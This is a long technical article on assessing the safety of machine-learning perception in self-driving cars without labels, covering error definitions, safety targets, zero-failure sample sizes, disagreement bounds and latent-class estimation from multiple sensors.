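# Assessing the safety of machine-learning perception without ground-truth labels

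## Perception errors, labels and safety cases

Machine-learning perception uses trained models to turn raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a road vehicle, the data come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks convert the data into a list of nearby objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, and often identify lanes and free space too. Planning software uses this description to choose a path and a speed, so a perception error can cause a driving error.

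Engineers normally count perception errors by comparing a perception system's output with human-labelled data. Almost no data collected on the road is labelled, and for some quantities nobody could say what the correct label would be. Researchers have therefore looked for other measurements, such as whether two sensors agree, and for ways to argue from those measurements to a claim about safety.

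### A pedestrian detector at dusk

A car is driving down a city street at dusk when a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb forty metres ahead, between two parked vans. The car's pedestrian detector is a *perception component*, a part of the system that turns sensor data into objects, lanes or free space for the planner to act on. If the detector outputs no box for the woman, she is a *missed object*. A box around a litter bin, or one well away from any pedestrian, is a *false detection*. Much of the literature calls these errors false negatives and false positives.

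The *ground truth* is the actual state of the surroundings that the output should match, for example that one woman is at this spot, walking at this speed. A *label* is a person's or machine's record of the ground truth for one piece of data, and it may be wrong. A *reference* is whatever testers compare the output with when they count errors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) strictly separates ground truth, which describes the world perfectly, from a reference, which only approximates it with data from a better perception system than the one under test.

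The best source of reference data depends on the test. Annotators who draw boxes on the car's own recordings need no extra equipment, but they can hardly mark a pedestrian who was hidden from the sensors behind a van. A high-precision satellite receiver gives a pedestrian's position to within a few centimetres, but it is carried in a backpack that changes how the wearer looks to the sensors, and ordinary passers-by do not carry one. A drone overhead has a clear view of pedestrians behind vans but sees poorly through treetops.

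Counting errors also requires a rule for matching detected boxes to labelled ones. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) sets out the choices involved. The tracking challenge of nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving, accepts a match when the centres of the two boxes are within 2 metres of each other. If the detector places a pedestrian 2.5 metres from her label, that one misplaced box adds both a missed object and a false detection to the tally. Hoss also describes a truck whose rear end is the only part detected. Only the rear end matters to the car behind, but the centres of the detected and labelled boxes can be too far apart to match. The tally also depends on how the rules treat people hidden behind vehicles, a single missed frame in an otherwise continuous track, and a cyclist reported as a pedestrian.

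Hoss concludes that nobody can define perception errors fully objectively, partly because labelling instructions always leave room for judgement. An error rate therefore depends on the counting rules as well as the detector, and the same detector on the same street can have two different miss rates that are both correct under their own rules.

### Five ways in which labels fail

Most driving data are never labelled. For example, nobody draws boxes around objects in the images that customers' cars record at dusk. Offline software can label recordings without human help and at far lower cost, but Hoss and colleagues note that this generally lowers the quality of the reference.

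Labels can also come too late if the street changes between the drive and the annotation. Annotating after the drive does let offline software use frames from both before and after the moment being labelled. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters. Many detection datasets do not contain them, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Labels for traffic recorded before scooters appeared would not have exposed this error.

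Partial coverage is harder to notice because a partly labelled dataset looks like a fully labelled one. In nuScenes, the lidar records 20 times a second and the cameras 12 times, but the evaluation uses labelled frames only twice a second. The evaluation also leaves out bicycles in racks and objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on their class. An object needs at least one lidar or radar return to receive a label. If the woman in the dark coat produced none, she would have no label, and missing her would not count as an error. KITTI, an older driving dataset, has whole image regions without annotations. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, had to set aside 2,454 car detections that fell in such regions or on vans, because those detections were not necessarily wrong.

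Some labels are wrong. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, shows lane markings whose annotation changes from one frame to the next while the car stands still, and annotated lines on stretches of road with no visible marking. Wrong labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. They also limit how low an error rate a test can confirm. If one label in a thousand is wrong, counting disagreements with the labels cannot by itself confirm that the detector errs only once in ten thousand cases. Hoss and colleagues similarly point out that rare faults in automatic reference systems hardly matter in a small research test but are likely to appear in the amount of driving that safety assurance needs.

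The last failure is different because no amount of labelling removes it. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied the dashboard symbol that shows the driver whether a lane keeping system currently detects the lane markings. Checking the symbol directly would have required knowing whether the markings were perceivable in each of 39,800 seconds of driving. No such labels exist, because perceivability depends on wear, contrast, light, weather and the camera, it varies continuously, and there is no agreed standard for where "perceivable" ends.

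A case from outside the road sector suggests that the label for the worn lane marking is partly impossible and partly just badly specified. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) found that even the most dedicated annotators did not fully agree on the ground truth in murky water. Part of the disagreement probably came from the instructions, which deliberately left out descriptions of particular objects. Tighter instructions would have brought the annotators closer together. Similarly, a committee could rule that a lane marking is "perceivable" if it is visible to a person with normal sight at the camera's position. Annotators would then agree more often, but on the committee's convention, and a particular camera with a particular exposure might still fail to capture the line.

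### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It makes claims, which are statements that can be true or false, for instance that the detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians who are about to cross at dusk. The evidence is what somebody observed, such as a count of misses in labelled recordings. The argument consists of the premises that link the evidence to the claim. Here the premises would include at least that the labels were right, that the recordings resemble the streets where the car will drive, and that there were enough recordings. Any of these premises can be false even if the count is accurate.

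UL 4600, an industry standard for autonomous products, follows this pattern. It lists claims and gives manufacturers much freedom in how they support them. According to Hoss and colleagues, the claim that perception performs acceptably needs, at a minimum, the rates of missed objects and false detections as evidence. Hoss accepts that such rates contribute to a safety case only if the manufacturer has clearly defined how these errors are counted.

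The streets where the car will drive are part of its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, including geography, time of day, weather and the kind of road and traffic. A car's domain might be urban roads up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk, without snow. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can occur even when the car stays within its operational design domain. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish shift over time, as when seasons and fashions change or a sensor ages, from a mismatch present from the start, as when the test recordings came from a different camera. In either case, a miss rate measured on the test data may not hold in use.

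### From tolerable harm to a limit on errors

For road vehicles, the main framework for deciding how many perception errors are acceptable is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, concerns hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a working camera's software misses a person in a dark coat at dusk. A camera with a failed chip falls under a different standard, ISO 26262.

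The chain of targets starts with an *acceptance criterion*, which the standard defines as representing "the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". One common rationale is that the new system should be at least as good overall as what it replaces. The next level is the *validation target*, a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2022) describes this target as an amount of testing, in hours or representative miles. Developers can also split a global criterion into separate targets for classes of scenario (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). Pedestrians crossing at dusk, for example, could have their own target.

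The *performance target*, at the bottom of the chain, is a limit on the error rate of one component. Developers derive it from what is acceptable for the whole vehicle. Patel and Jung point out that ISO 21448 uses the term without defining it.

An annex of the standard has a worked example of the step from criterion to test effort, which Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, take apart. The tolerable rate of a harm appears there as a product:

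tolerable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(dangerous situation) × P(nobody can avert it) × P(harm of the given severity)

This example applies the method to false detections, using invented numbers. The hazardous behaviour is hard braking for a pedestrian who is not there (phantom braking), and the harm is an injury when the car behind collides with the braking car. The tolerable rate is one injury in 10 million hours. A car is following closely in 5% of phantom braking events, its driver fails to react in time in 20% of those, and 10% of the resulting collisions injure somebody. The three probabilities multiply to 0.001, so the tolerable rate of phantom braking is one event in 10,000 hours. If these events occur at random and independently, the validation target for 95% confidence is about 30,000 hours of driving without one.

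If the planner brakes hard for one in every hundred false pedestrians, the detector's performance target is at most one false pedestrian per hundred hours.

Putze and colleagues raise three objections to the annex. First, the later probabilities in its chain should be conditional on everything earlier, but the notation omits those conditions. Second, it treats one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury and their contributions should be added. Third, it treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. For example, a system that works only in traffic jams will have a truck in front of it more often than one that works everywhere. Putze and colleagues instead propose an upper bound that sums over every identified combination of triggering condition (a circumstance, such as ice on a truck's roof, that starts the dangerous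 reaction), hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This is sounder than the annex's method but needs many more numbers, most of them specific to the system. The bound also holds only if all harm arises through the identified combinations.

The binding clauses of ISO 21448 that Putze and colleagues examined allow a purely qualitative evaluation of risk instead of a numerical one. Studies also often test a component without deriving its error limit from a vehicle-level requirement. For example, Patel and Jung test a lidar detector against limits of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on its share of wrong detections, but leave the choice of limit to the vehicle-level safety argument.

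### How many error-free cases a target needs

Once there is a limit, simple probability gives the smallest amount of data that could show a detector to be within it. Call the limit α. Call one independent trial a unit, for example one encounter with a pedestrian at dusk, and score each unit as correct or wrong. Suppose the detector is in truth slightly too bad, with an error rate just above α. It handles one unit correctly with a probability of about 1 − α, and n independent units in a row with a probability of about (1 − α)ⁿ. A tester who sees n correct units and declares the target met would be making a mistake in that case. To keep the chance of this mistake at or below a chosen δ, the tester needs

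(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

This is the zero-failure bound. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 it is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 units without an error. With the same δ, the tester needs 2,995 units for α = 0.001 and 29,956 for α = 0.0001. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − α) is close to −α for small α, the bound is about 3/α, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 30,000 hours in the braking example come from the same reasoning, with hours in place of units.

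The bound is a minimum because it assumes no errors. At α = 0.01, a single error among the units raises the requirement from 299 to 473. Patel and Jung also stress that the bound applies only to showing that a detector stays within its limit. Showing that a detector *exceeds* its limit can take just a few units if many of them contain errors.

The minimum of 299 frames for α = 0.01 applies only if the frames are independent. A camera that records ten frames a second collects that many in half a minute, but they prove very little. The woman in the dark coat appears in dozens of consecutive frames, at nearly the same distance, in the same light and against the same vans. A detector that misses or finds her in one frame will probably do the same in the next, so the frames amount to something closer to one trial than fifty. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames, twenty times the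 minimum, but they come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and 150 is only half the minimum. Even 150 may be generous, because some scenes are cut from one continuous recording and share the vehicle, the day and the weather.

At α = 0.0001, the unit makes a large practical difference. About 30,000 scenes of 20 seconds each add up to 166 hours of driving, or 1.2 million frames at two labelled frames a second. All of this would have to be processed without an error, and it would cover only one condition, such as dusk. Targets for the whole vehicle are stricter. Hoss and colleagues report a proposed target of one safety-critical failure in a billion hours, which is about seven trillion frames at the same labelling rate.

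### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety

A team with unlimited correct labels could measure the detector's average miss rate as precisely as it liked, but would still know rather little about safety.

Most perception errors don't affect driving, because most objects within sensor range are not on a course that crosses the car's. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, contrast a pedestrian crossing in front of the car with a vehicle 50 metres behind it that is driving the other way. A detector that misses the pedestrian has the same recall, the share of real objects found, as one that misses the vehicle. Their alternative weights each object by how critical it is to perceive, judged largely by the time left until a collision or near miss, multiplied by how severe an impact would be. The worst object in the scene then counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one.

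Averages also hide poor performance on rare groups. Abrecht and colleagues mention wheelchair users, who appear in road data much less often than people on foot. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, missing all of them lowers a detector's average detection rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Other researchers judge perception errors by their effect on the planner. Hoss and colleagues describe one such metric, the planning KL divergence. Testers give a trained planner the labelled objects, then the detector's objects, and measure how much the planner's prediction of the car's path changes. Under this metric, the detectors in a nuScenes competition would have ranked significantly differently. However, the result applies only to the planner used in the test, and a software update to that planner can make a harmless error dangerous.

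Hoss notes that a detector can find every road user and still cause an accident by getting a property wrong, such as a pedestrian's walking speed.

### Measurement basis

A *measurement basis* is the kind of observation used to infer a claim about perception errors. The familiar one is comparison with labels. Others are agreement between sensors, the confidence values a model assigns to its output, the consistency of that output from frame to frame, and the record of what happened to the car afterwards. Each relies on its own assumptions. For example, when camera and lidar both detect nothing on the road at dusk, we can conclude that the road is empty only if the two do not tend to miss the same pedestrian in a dark coat at the same moment.

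## What unlabelled data can and cannot show about error rates

Suppose a team photographs 1,000 different kerbs at dusk and runs a pedestrian detector on every image. The detector reports a pedestrian in 400 images and nobody in the other 600. The team has no labels and wants to know how often the detector was wrong.

Two sets of labels would fit everything the team has observed. In set A, the detector is wrong in only 10 of the 600 images where it reported nobody, so its error rate is 1%. In set B, a further 290 of those 600 images contain a person in dark clothes whom the camera recorded as a patch of shadow, so the error rate is 30%. The pixels, outputs and confidence values are identical in both cases. Any formula based only on these data must therefore give the same estimate for A and B, which will be wrong by at least 14.5 percentage points for one of them. Collecting a million images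 would not help, because both sets of labels could grow in proportion.

Set B is probably as absurd as it looks, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the data. Someone may know roughly how many people stand on kerbs at dusk or how well this camera performs in low light, or may have looked at the images, which is a form of labelling. Every label-free estimate of an error rate depends on some such assumption about how inputs, outputs and truth are related.

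### The limit in formal terms

Steinhardt and Liang (2016) point out in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* that, without assumptions, the probability of each possible true label given an input could be anything, because unlabelled data contain no information about it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this limit remains even for someone who knows the full distribution of the labelled training data and the exact distribution of the new inputs. For an arbitrary classifier, this knowledge determines the accuracy on the new data if and only if it is consistent with just one relation between inputs and true labels. Therefore, no single method can work for every kind of distribution shift.

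Their example uses overlapping bell curves, but the invented counts below illustrate the same point. A labelled set has 500 image crops with a pedestrian and 500 without. The detector correctly reports a pedestrian in 400 crops and falsely reports one in 50. In a new district, it reports a pedestrian in 170 of 1,000 unlabelled crops. For simplicity, the detector's yes-or-no output is the only relevant feature of a crop in this example.

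Perhaps pedestrians are rarer in the new district but look the same as before (label shift). Then 100 crops contain a pedestrian. The detector finds 80 of them, misses 20 and makes 90 false detections, for a total of 170 reports and an error rate of 11%. Or perhaps the detector's positive and negative results are as reliable as before, and only their proportions have changed (covariate shift). Then 8 in 9 reports are right, and 2 in 11 of the crops without a report contain a pedestrian. That gives about 19 false detections and 151 misses, an error rate of 17%. Both explanations fit the 170 reports, but the detector misses one pedestrian in five under label shift and half of them under covariate shift.

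*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the limit to models that output a set of possible classes instead of one. It shows that labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs cannot guarantee, for every class, that usefully small sets contain the true class at a stated rate, unless something restricts the relation between the input and the true class. A rare group such as wheelchair users would need this guarantee for each class.

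Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks whether a large supply of unlabelled inputs can replace labels. The evaluator has some labelled examples, which the developer may have used in training, and can run the model on any number of fresh inputs. Suppose the labelled examples leave more than one candidate for the true rule. The model may follow one candidate while the truth follows another, and the evaluator would see the same answers if the model were perfect. More unlabelled inputs therefore cannot reduce the evaluator's error to zero. The minimum number of labels needed depends on how rich the family of possible rules is. For example, if the true rule is whether the number of "yes" answers in some hidden subset of *d* yes-or-no features is odd, the evaluator needs on the order of *d* labels. Talwar shows that unlabelled inputs become useful once the evaluator has that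 many. The theorem gives no such number for a camera, because nobody can write down the family of rules that separates pedestrians from shadows.

### What each assumption makes possible

Old labelled data can be reweighted to estimate the error rate on new inputs if the relation between input and truth has not changed. Suppose 90% of the labelled images come from daytime, with a miss rate of 1%, and 10% from dusk, with a miss rate of 6%. The overall miss rate is 1.5%. For a car that drives half the time in daytime and half at dusk, the estimate rises to 3.5%, and calculating it requires no labels from that car. The method fails for any condition missing from the labelled data, such as snow, because there are no examples to reweight. It also fails if the relation between input and truth changes. For example, a dark patch between two vans may nearly always have been a shadow in the labelled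 recordings but now quite often be a person. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that this relation is unchanged. The paper addresses the harder case in which the population and the quality of the data change together, as when a car enters a new city with a dirty lens.

Another assumption is that the model's confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are right. The error rate is then one minus the average confidence. But checking calibration requires ground-truth labels, and a team that has checked it only on data from summer afternoons does not know whether it holds at dusk.

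The remaining assumption, *conditional independence*, applies to several sources, such as a camera, a lidar and a radar. It means that once the true state is fixed, knowing one source's error does not help predict another's. Steinhardt and Liang prove that with three such sources, the pattern of agreement is enough to recover the error rates, even if the new data look nothing like the training data. Two sources are not enough. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for unreliable annotators. With one annotator, a continuum of different truths fits the same data, and two are not generally enough to determine the truth either.

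Even with three independent sources, the team must also assume that the sources are broadly right, because the pattern of agreement would be the same if "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" swapped meanings. The team also needs more data as the rarest class gets rarer, which is a problem when that class is people stepping off kerbs.

### Disagreement proves errors, but agreement does not rule them out

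There is one useful thing that unlabelled data can show with almost no assumptions. Let detectors A and B answer the same yes-or-no question about each image. Wherever they differ, at least one of them is wrong. If they differ on a share *d* of the images, their error rates *e* must satisfy

e(A) + e(B) ≥ d,

so at least one of them is wrong on at least d/2 of the images. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) already used disagreement in this way, as a lower bound on error.

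If d = 4%, the detectors differ on 40 of the 1,000 images. They therefore make at least 40 errors between them, and at least one detector makes 20 or more, an error rate of at least 2%. The bound does not identify which one. Each detector could make 20 errors, or one could make all 40. These bounds are certain for the 1,000 images, but estimates for dusk streets in general are subject to sampling error. If the images are independent, the team can be 95% confident only that the detectors disagree at least 3% of the time, which means at least one has an error rate of 1.5% or more.

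The 960 images on which the detectors agree put no upper limit on error. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) gives the exact relation for yes-or-no questions, which for two detectors comes to

average error rate = d/2 + share of images on which both are wrong.

If two detectors disagree on 4% of images (d = 4%), their average error rate is 2% if they are never wrong together and 22% if they are wrong together on a fifth of the images. Even if they never disagree (d = 0), their average error rate could be anything, because both may miss the same people in dark coats.

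The bound needs a correction for positions. Suppose a box counts as correct if it is within 2 metres of the pedestrian. Two correct boxes on opposite sides of the pedestrian can be up to 4 metres apart, so only a gap of more than 4 metres proves that at least one is wrong.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, turns this asymmetry into an alarm that needs even less data. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One grader gave 5 wins to the first answer, 10 wins to the second and 10 ties, while the other gave 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel checked all 351 possible totals for the correct verdicts and found none under which both graders could be more than 46% right on all three kinds of verdict. A requirement of 50% would therefore have set off the alarm without anyone knowing any of the correct verdicts.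 Two graders with identical totals would never set it off (*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, 2025).

Corrada-Emmanuel compares these devices to smoke alarms, which do not identify what set them off. One possible cause is that the test has no correct answers. For example, two lane detectors that disagree about a worn marking may both be working well if nobody has settled what "perceivable" means.

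### Are real shifts benign?

Set B was contrived, and there is good evidence that methods that ought to fail in theory often do well in practice. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, describe training a network twice on the same data with different random seeds. In principle, the two copies could disagree anywhere from never to twice as often as they err, but their disagreement rate was remarkably close to their error rate. Garg and colleagues proved that no method works everywhere, then proposed one based on a confidence threshold. It predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods on image and language datasets with many kinds of shift, including corrupted images and new subpopulations.

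But researchers needed labels to establish that these shifts were benign, and the finding applies only to the particular shifts they studied. Jiang and Baek's result concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that under shift, agreement can even rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

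Natural shifts can also be harmful. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings made by a coastal radar in China over three days as the sea changed. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and estimated its error rate on the other 70. In the yes-or-no task, five estimators based on the detector's confidence, including Garg and colleagues' threshold method, were off by 27 to 32 percentage points on average, with every level of true error weighted equally. The estimators mostly underestimated the error, and were least accurate where the detector had degraded most.

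Zang and colleagues' own two methods were off by only 2 to 4 percentage points, but they assume that the share of each class is the same as in training. That is reasonable for a radar watching the same buoys, but not for a car that drives from a suburb into a city centre. Even 2 percentage points is about 200 times an error limit of one in 10,000. An estimator with errors this large can show that a detector has deteriorated badly, but it cannot confirm that the detector meets such a strict target.

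### Four uses of a measurement

How much the limit matters depends on the purpose of the measurement.

Refuting a safety claim is the easiest use of unlabelled data. If a manufacturer says that its two detectors each err on fewer than 1% of a set of images, but they disagree on 4% of those images, the claim must be false.

Comparing the error rates of two versions of a yes-or-no detector requires labels only for the images on which they disagree. When they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so those images cannot affect the difference between their error rates. If the versions disagree on 40 of 1,000 images, and the new version is right on 28 of those and the old one on 12, the new version makes 16 fewer errors per thousand images. Its own error rate could still be anything from 1.2% upwards.

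An alarm in operation requires a signal that usually changes when errors become more frequent. The signal does not have to measure the error rate, and some false alarms are tolerable. An alarm is much stronger evidence of deterioration than its absence is of stable performance, because some kinds of deterioration leave the signal unchanged.

Bounding an error rate is the hardest task to do with unlabelled data. To support the claim that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the evidence has to rule out every possible set of labels that would give a higher miss rate. Unlabelled data can do that only when combined with a strong enough assumption.

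### Monitoring while the labels are missing

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) works out the alarm case in some detail for fraud detection, where it may take weeks or months after the decision to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. The framework sorts the available proxies into seven categories, each with blind spots.

| Proxy | What it tracks | Main blind spot |
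|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | The model's output scores | The truth changes but the scores do not |
| Feature drift | The inputs | The truth changes but the inputs do not; harmless changes also register |
| Uncertainty | The model's confidence | The model is confidently wrong |
| Disagreement | Differences between models | Errors that all the models share |
| Operational signals | Manual reviews, complaints, overrides | Slow, and sensitive to changes in policy or staffing |
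| Outcome maturity | Labels that arrive early | Early labels may be unrepresentative |
| Automated proxy labels | Rules, outside alerts, confident predictions | Mistakes in the substitute labels |

Some categories of unlabelled proxy can detect failures that others miss. But if the relation between inputs and true labels changes while the inputs and the model's confidence stay the same, no combination of unlabelled proxies can detect the change.

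Solozobov tested the first three categories on about 590,000 card transactions, training a simple model on the first 30 days and monitoring five further 30-day windows. Adding noise to three of the 52 monitored features lowered the combined score clearly below its undisturbed level in all five windows. In another run, Solozobov left the features alone and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate until the fraud rate fell to 0.2%, but the score did not change in any window.

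Neither result is surprising. In the relabelling run the monitors received the same inputs as before, so they could not have reacted. The noise pushed the drift index above 12, against an alarm threshold of 0.25. The experiment illustrates which kinds of change the monitors can and cannot detect, but gives little idea of how they would perform under gradual, natural drift. The score also fell from 0.75 to 0.29 with no added drift, mainly because it depends on the age and completeness of the latest labels. It measures the quality of the evidence, so a low score does not mean that the model has got worse.

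Solozobov proposes to address the blind spot by checking against ground truth at regular intervals. This is easier for a bank, because its customers eventually report most fraudulent payments. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, nobody tells the manufacturer, so someone has to deliberately label a sample.

### Four questions for any measurement basis

- Is it tied to errors that matter? All 40 disagreements between two detectors might concern parked cars far behind the vehicle.
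- Is it independent of the system under test? A model's confidence comes from the same network as its mistakes. A second detector is better, but Zang and colleagues warn that two detectors with the same architecture and training data tend to make the same errors under shift, and their disagreement does not reveal these.
- Can anybody check its assumption? Calibration is checkable: label a few hundred outputs with a confidence near 0.9 and count how many are right. The claim that no unknown change has altered the relation between image and truth is much harder to check, because a sample covers only the conditions in which somebody collected it.
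- Does the assumption hold in the condition of use? In the radar experiment, thresholds tuned on one recording gave badly wrong error rates on others from the same three days. A calibration check on daytime images leaves the same doubt about dusk.

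## Estimating error rates from agreement between several sensors

Related work in medicine, where many diseases have no perfect test, predates the result that three independent sources can reveal one another's error rates. When a new blood test and an established one disagree, a clinic cannot tell from the comparison which is wrong. If the clinic treats the established test as the truth, it counts that test's mistakes as errors in the new one.

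*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of two tests together without treating either as the truth. The same mathematics applies to a camera, a lidar and a radar that each report whether there is a pedestrian at the kerb.

### The latent-class model

The model describes each test by its *sensitivity*, the probability of a positive result when the disease is present, and its *specificity*, the probability of a negative result when the disease is absent. For a pedestrian detector, one minus the sensitivity is the miss rate, and one minus the specificity is the rate of false detections in images without a pedestrian. The model also includes the *prevalence*, the share of images that contain a pedestrian.

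Nobody observes which images these are. Statisticians call such a hidden category a latent class, and a *latent-class model* infers it, along with each source's error rates, from the pattern of agreement. Let source k have sensitivity Seₖ and specificity Spₖ, let π be the prevalence, and write the source's answer sₖ as 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian". If the errors are conditionally independent, the probability of a pattern of answers s is

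P(s) = π · ∏ₖ Seₖ^(sₖ) · (1 − Seₖ)^(1 − sₖ) + (1 − π) · ∏ₖ (1 − Spₖ)^(sₖ) · Spₖ^(1 − sₖ).

The part before the plus sign covers images with a pedestrian, and the part after it covers images without one. Suppose 10% of images contain a pedestrian, and the sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.95 for the camera, 0.80 and 0.98 for the lidar, and 0.70 and 0.90 for the radar. The probability that a pedestrian is present and only the radar misses her is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.0216. The probability that no pedestrian is present and only the camera and lidar report one is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.0008. The pattern "camera yes, lidar yes, radar no" should therefore appear in about 22 of every 1,000 images, and 96% of those images contain a pedestrian.

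Estimation reverses this calculation by searching for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that make the observed pattern counts most probable.

Whether the error rates have a single solution depends on how many free counts the data provide relative to the number of unknowns. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains that three tests produce eight possible patterns of results, so seven counts can vary freely once the total is fixed. This matches the number of unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests provide only three free counts for five unknowns, which is too few for a single solution.

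Hui and Walter needed only two tests because they applied both to two populations with different prevalences, which gives six free counts for six unknowns. For a camera and a lidar, the two populations could be a street beside a school and a street on an industrial estate, but each sensor must have the same error rates on both streets. Noon and dusk would be a poor choice because the camera makes more errors at dusk. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population and warn that the two-population method can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar.

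### Three detectors and no labels

The arithmetic becomes simple enough for a pocket calculator if each detector is equally likely to err whether or not a pedestrian is present. Each detector then has a single accuracy p. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so under conditional independence their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Now rescale accuracy to c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect detector, and rescale agreement in the same way to C = 2a − 1. The equation becomes

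C₁₂ = c₁ · c₂.

The other two pairs give C₁₃ = c₁c₃ and C₂₃ = c₂c₃. Multiplying C₁₂ by C₁₃ and dividing by C₂₃ cancels everything except c₁ squared, so

c₁ = √(C₁₂ · C₁₃ / C₂₃), and p₁ = (1 + c₁) / 2.

Suppose detectors 1 and 2 agree on 90% of images, 1 and 3 on 86%, and 2 and 3 on 82%. The values of C are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64. Then c₁ = √(0.80 × 0.72 / 0.64) = √0.90 = 0.949, and detector 1 has an accuracy of 0.974. The same steps give 0.922 for detector 2 and 0.879 for detector 3. The negative square roots, which correspond to swapping the meanings of "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", fit the agreement rates equally well and give accuracies of 0.026, 0.078 and 0.121.

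Small changes in agreement can greatly change the estimated error rate of the best detector. If detectors 2 and 3 agreed on 80% of images instead of 82%, with the other two figures unchanged, the estimated error rate of detector 1 would fall from 2.6% to 1.0%. At 84% agreement, it would rise to 4.0%. At 78%, the formula would give detector 1 an accuracy above 100%, an impossible result that would show that an assumption has failed or that the team has too few images. With 1,000 independent images, an observed agreement of 82% is uncertain by more than two percentage points either way.

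The assumption of equal error rates is also unrealistic for rare objects. Suppose 1% of images contain a pedestrian and three broken detectors never report one. Because the detectors always agree, the simple formula gives each an accuracy of 100%, even though each misses every pedestrian. The full model separates sensitivity from specificity, but it also fails here because the data contain only one pattern of outputs.

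Estimating the rates of rare errors takes a lot of data even when every assumption holds. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates how much for a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, using two equally large populations with different prevalences. With 50,000 samples in total, the method would estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points and a specificity of 99.9% to within about 0.4 points, which is four times the false-positive rate. If 50,000 animals were known to be healthy, counting the positive results would narrow the specificity margin to about 0.03 points.

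### From object lists to yes-or-no answers

Audi and the Technical University of Munich applied the idea to car sensors because direct testing takes too long. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* that cars would have to drive about two billion hours without a fatal accident to show that the rate is at most one per billion hours.

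Redundant sensors could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the perception system passes an object to the planner only if at least two of three sensors confirm it, and the sensors err independently. To keep missed objects and false detections each to one per billion hours, each sensor can make each kind of error about once in 650 hours. Testing a sensor against that limit takes on the order of 1,000 hours. If the sensors always err together, redundancy doesn't reduce the testing, because each sensor has to meet the billion-hour target alone.

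Even 1,000 hours need a reference, from either expensive extra sensors or manual labels. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) therefore investigated whether error rates could be estimated by comparing the car's own sensors with one another.

A latent-class model needs yes-or-no answers, but a car sensor outputs a list of objects with positions. Berk and colleagues convert these lists to yes-or-no answers by choosing a limited area that all the sensors can see, such as a patch of road ahead. At each moment the area either contains at least one object or is empty, and each sensor reports one or the other. With n sensors there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, as with n blood tests.

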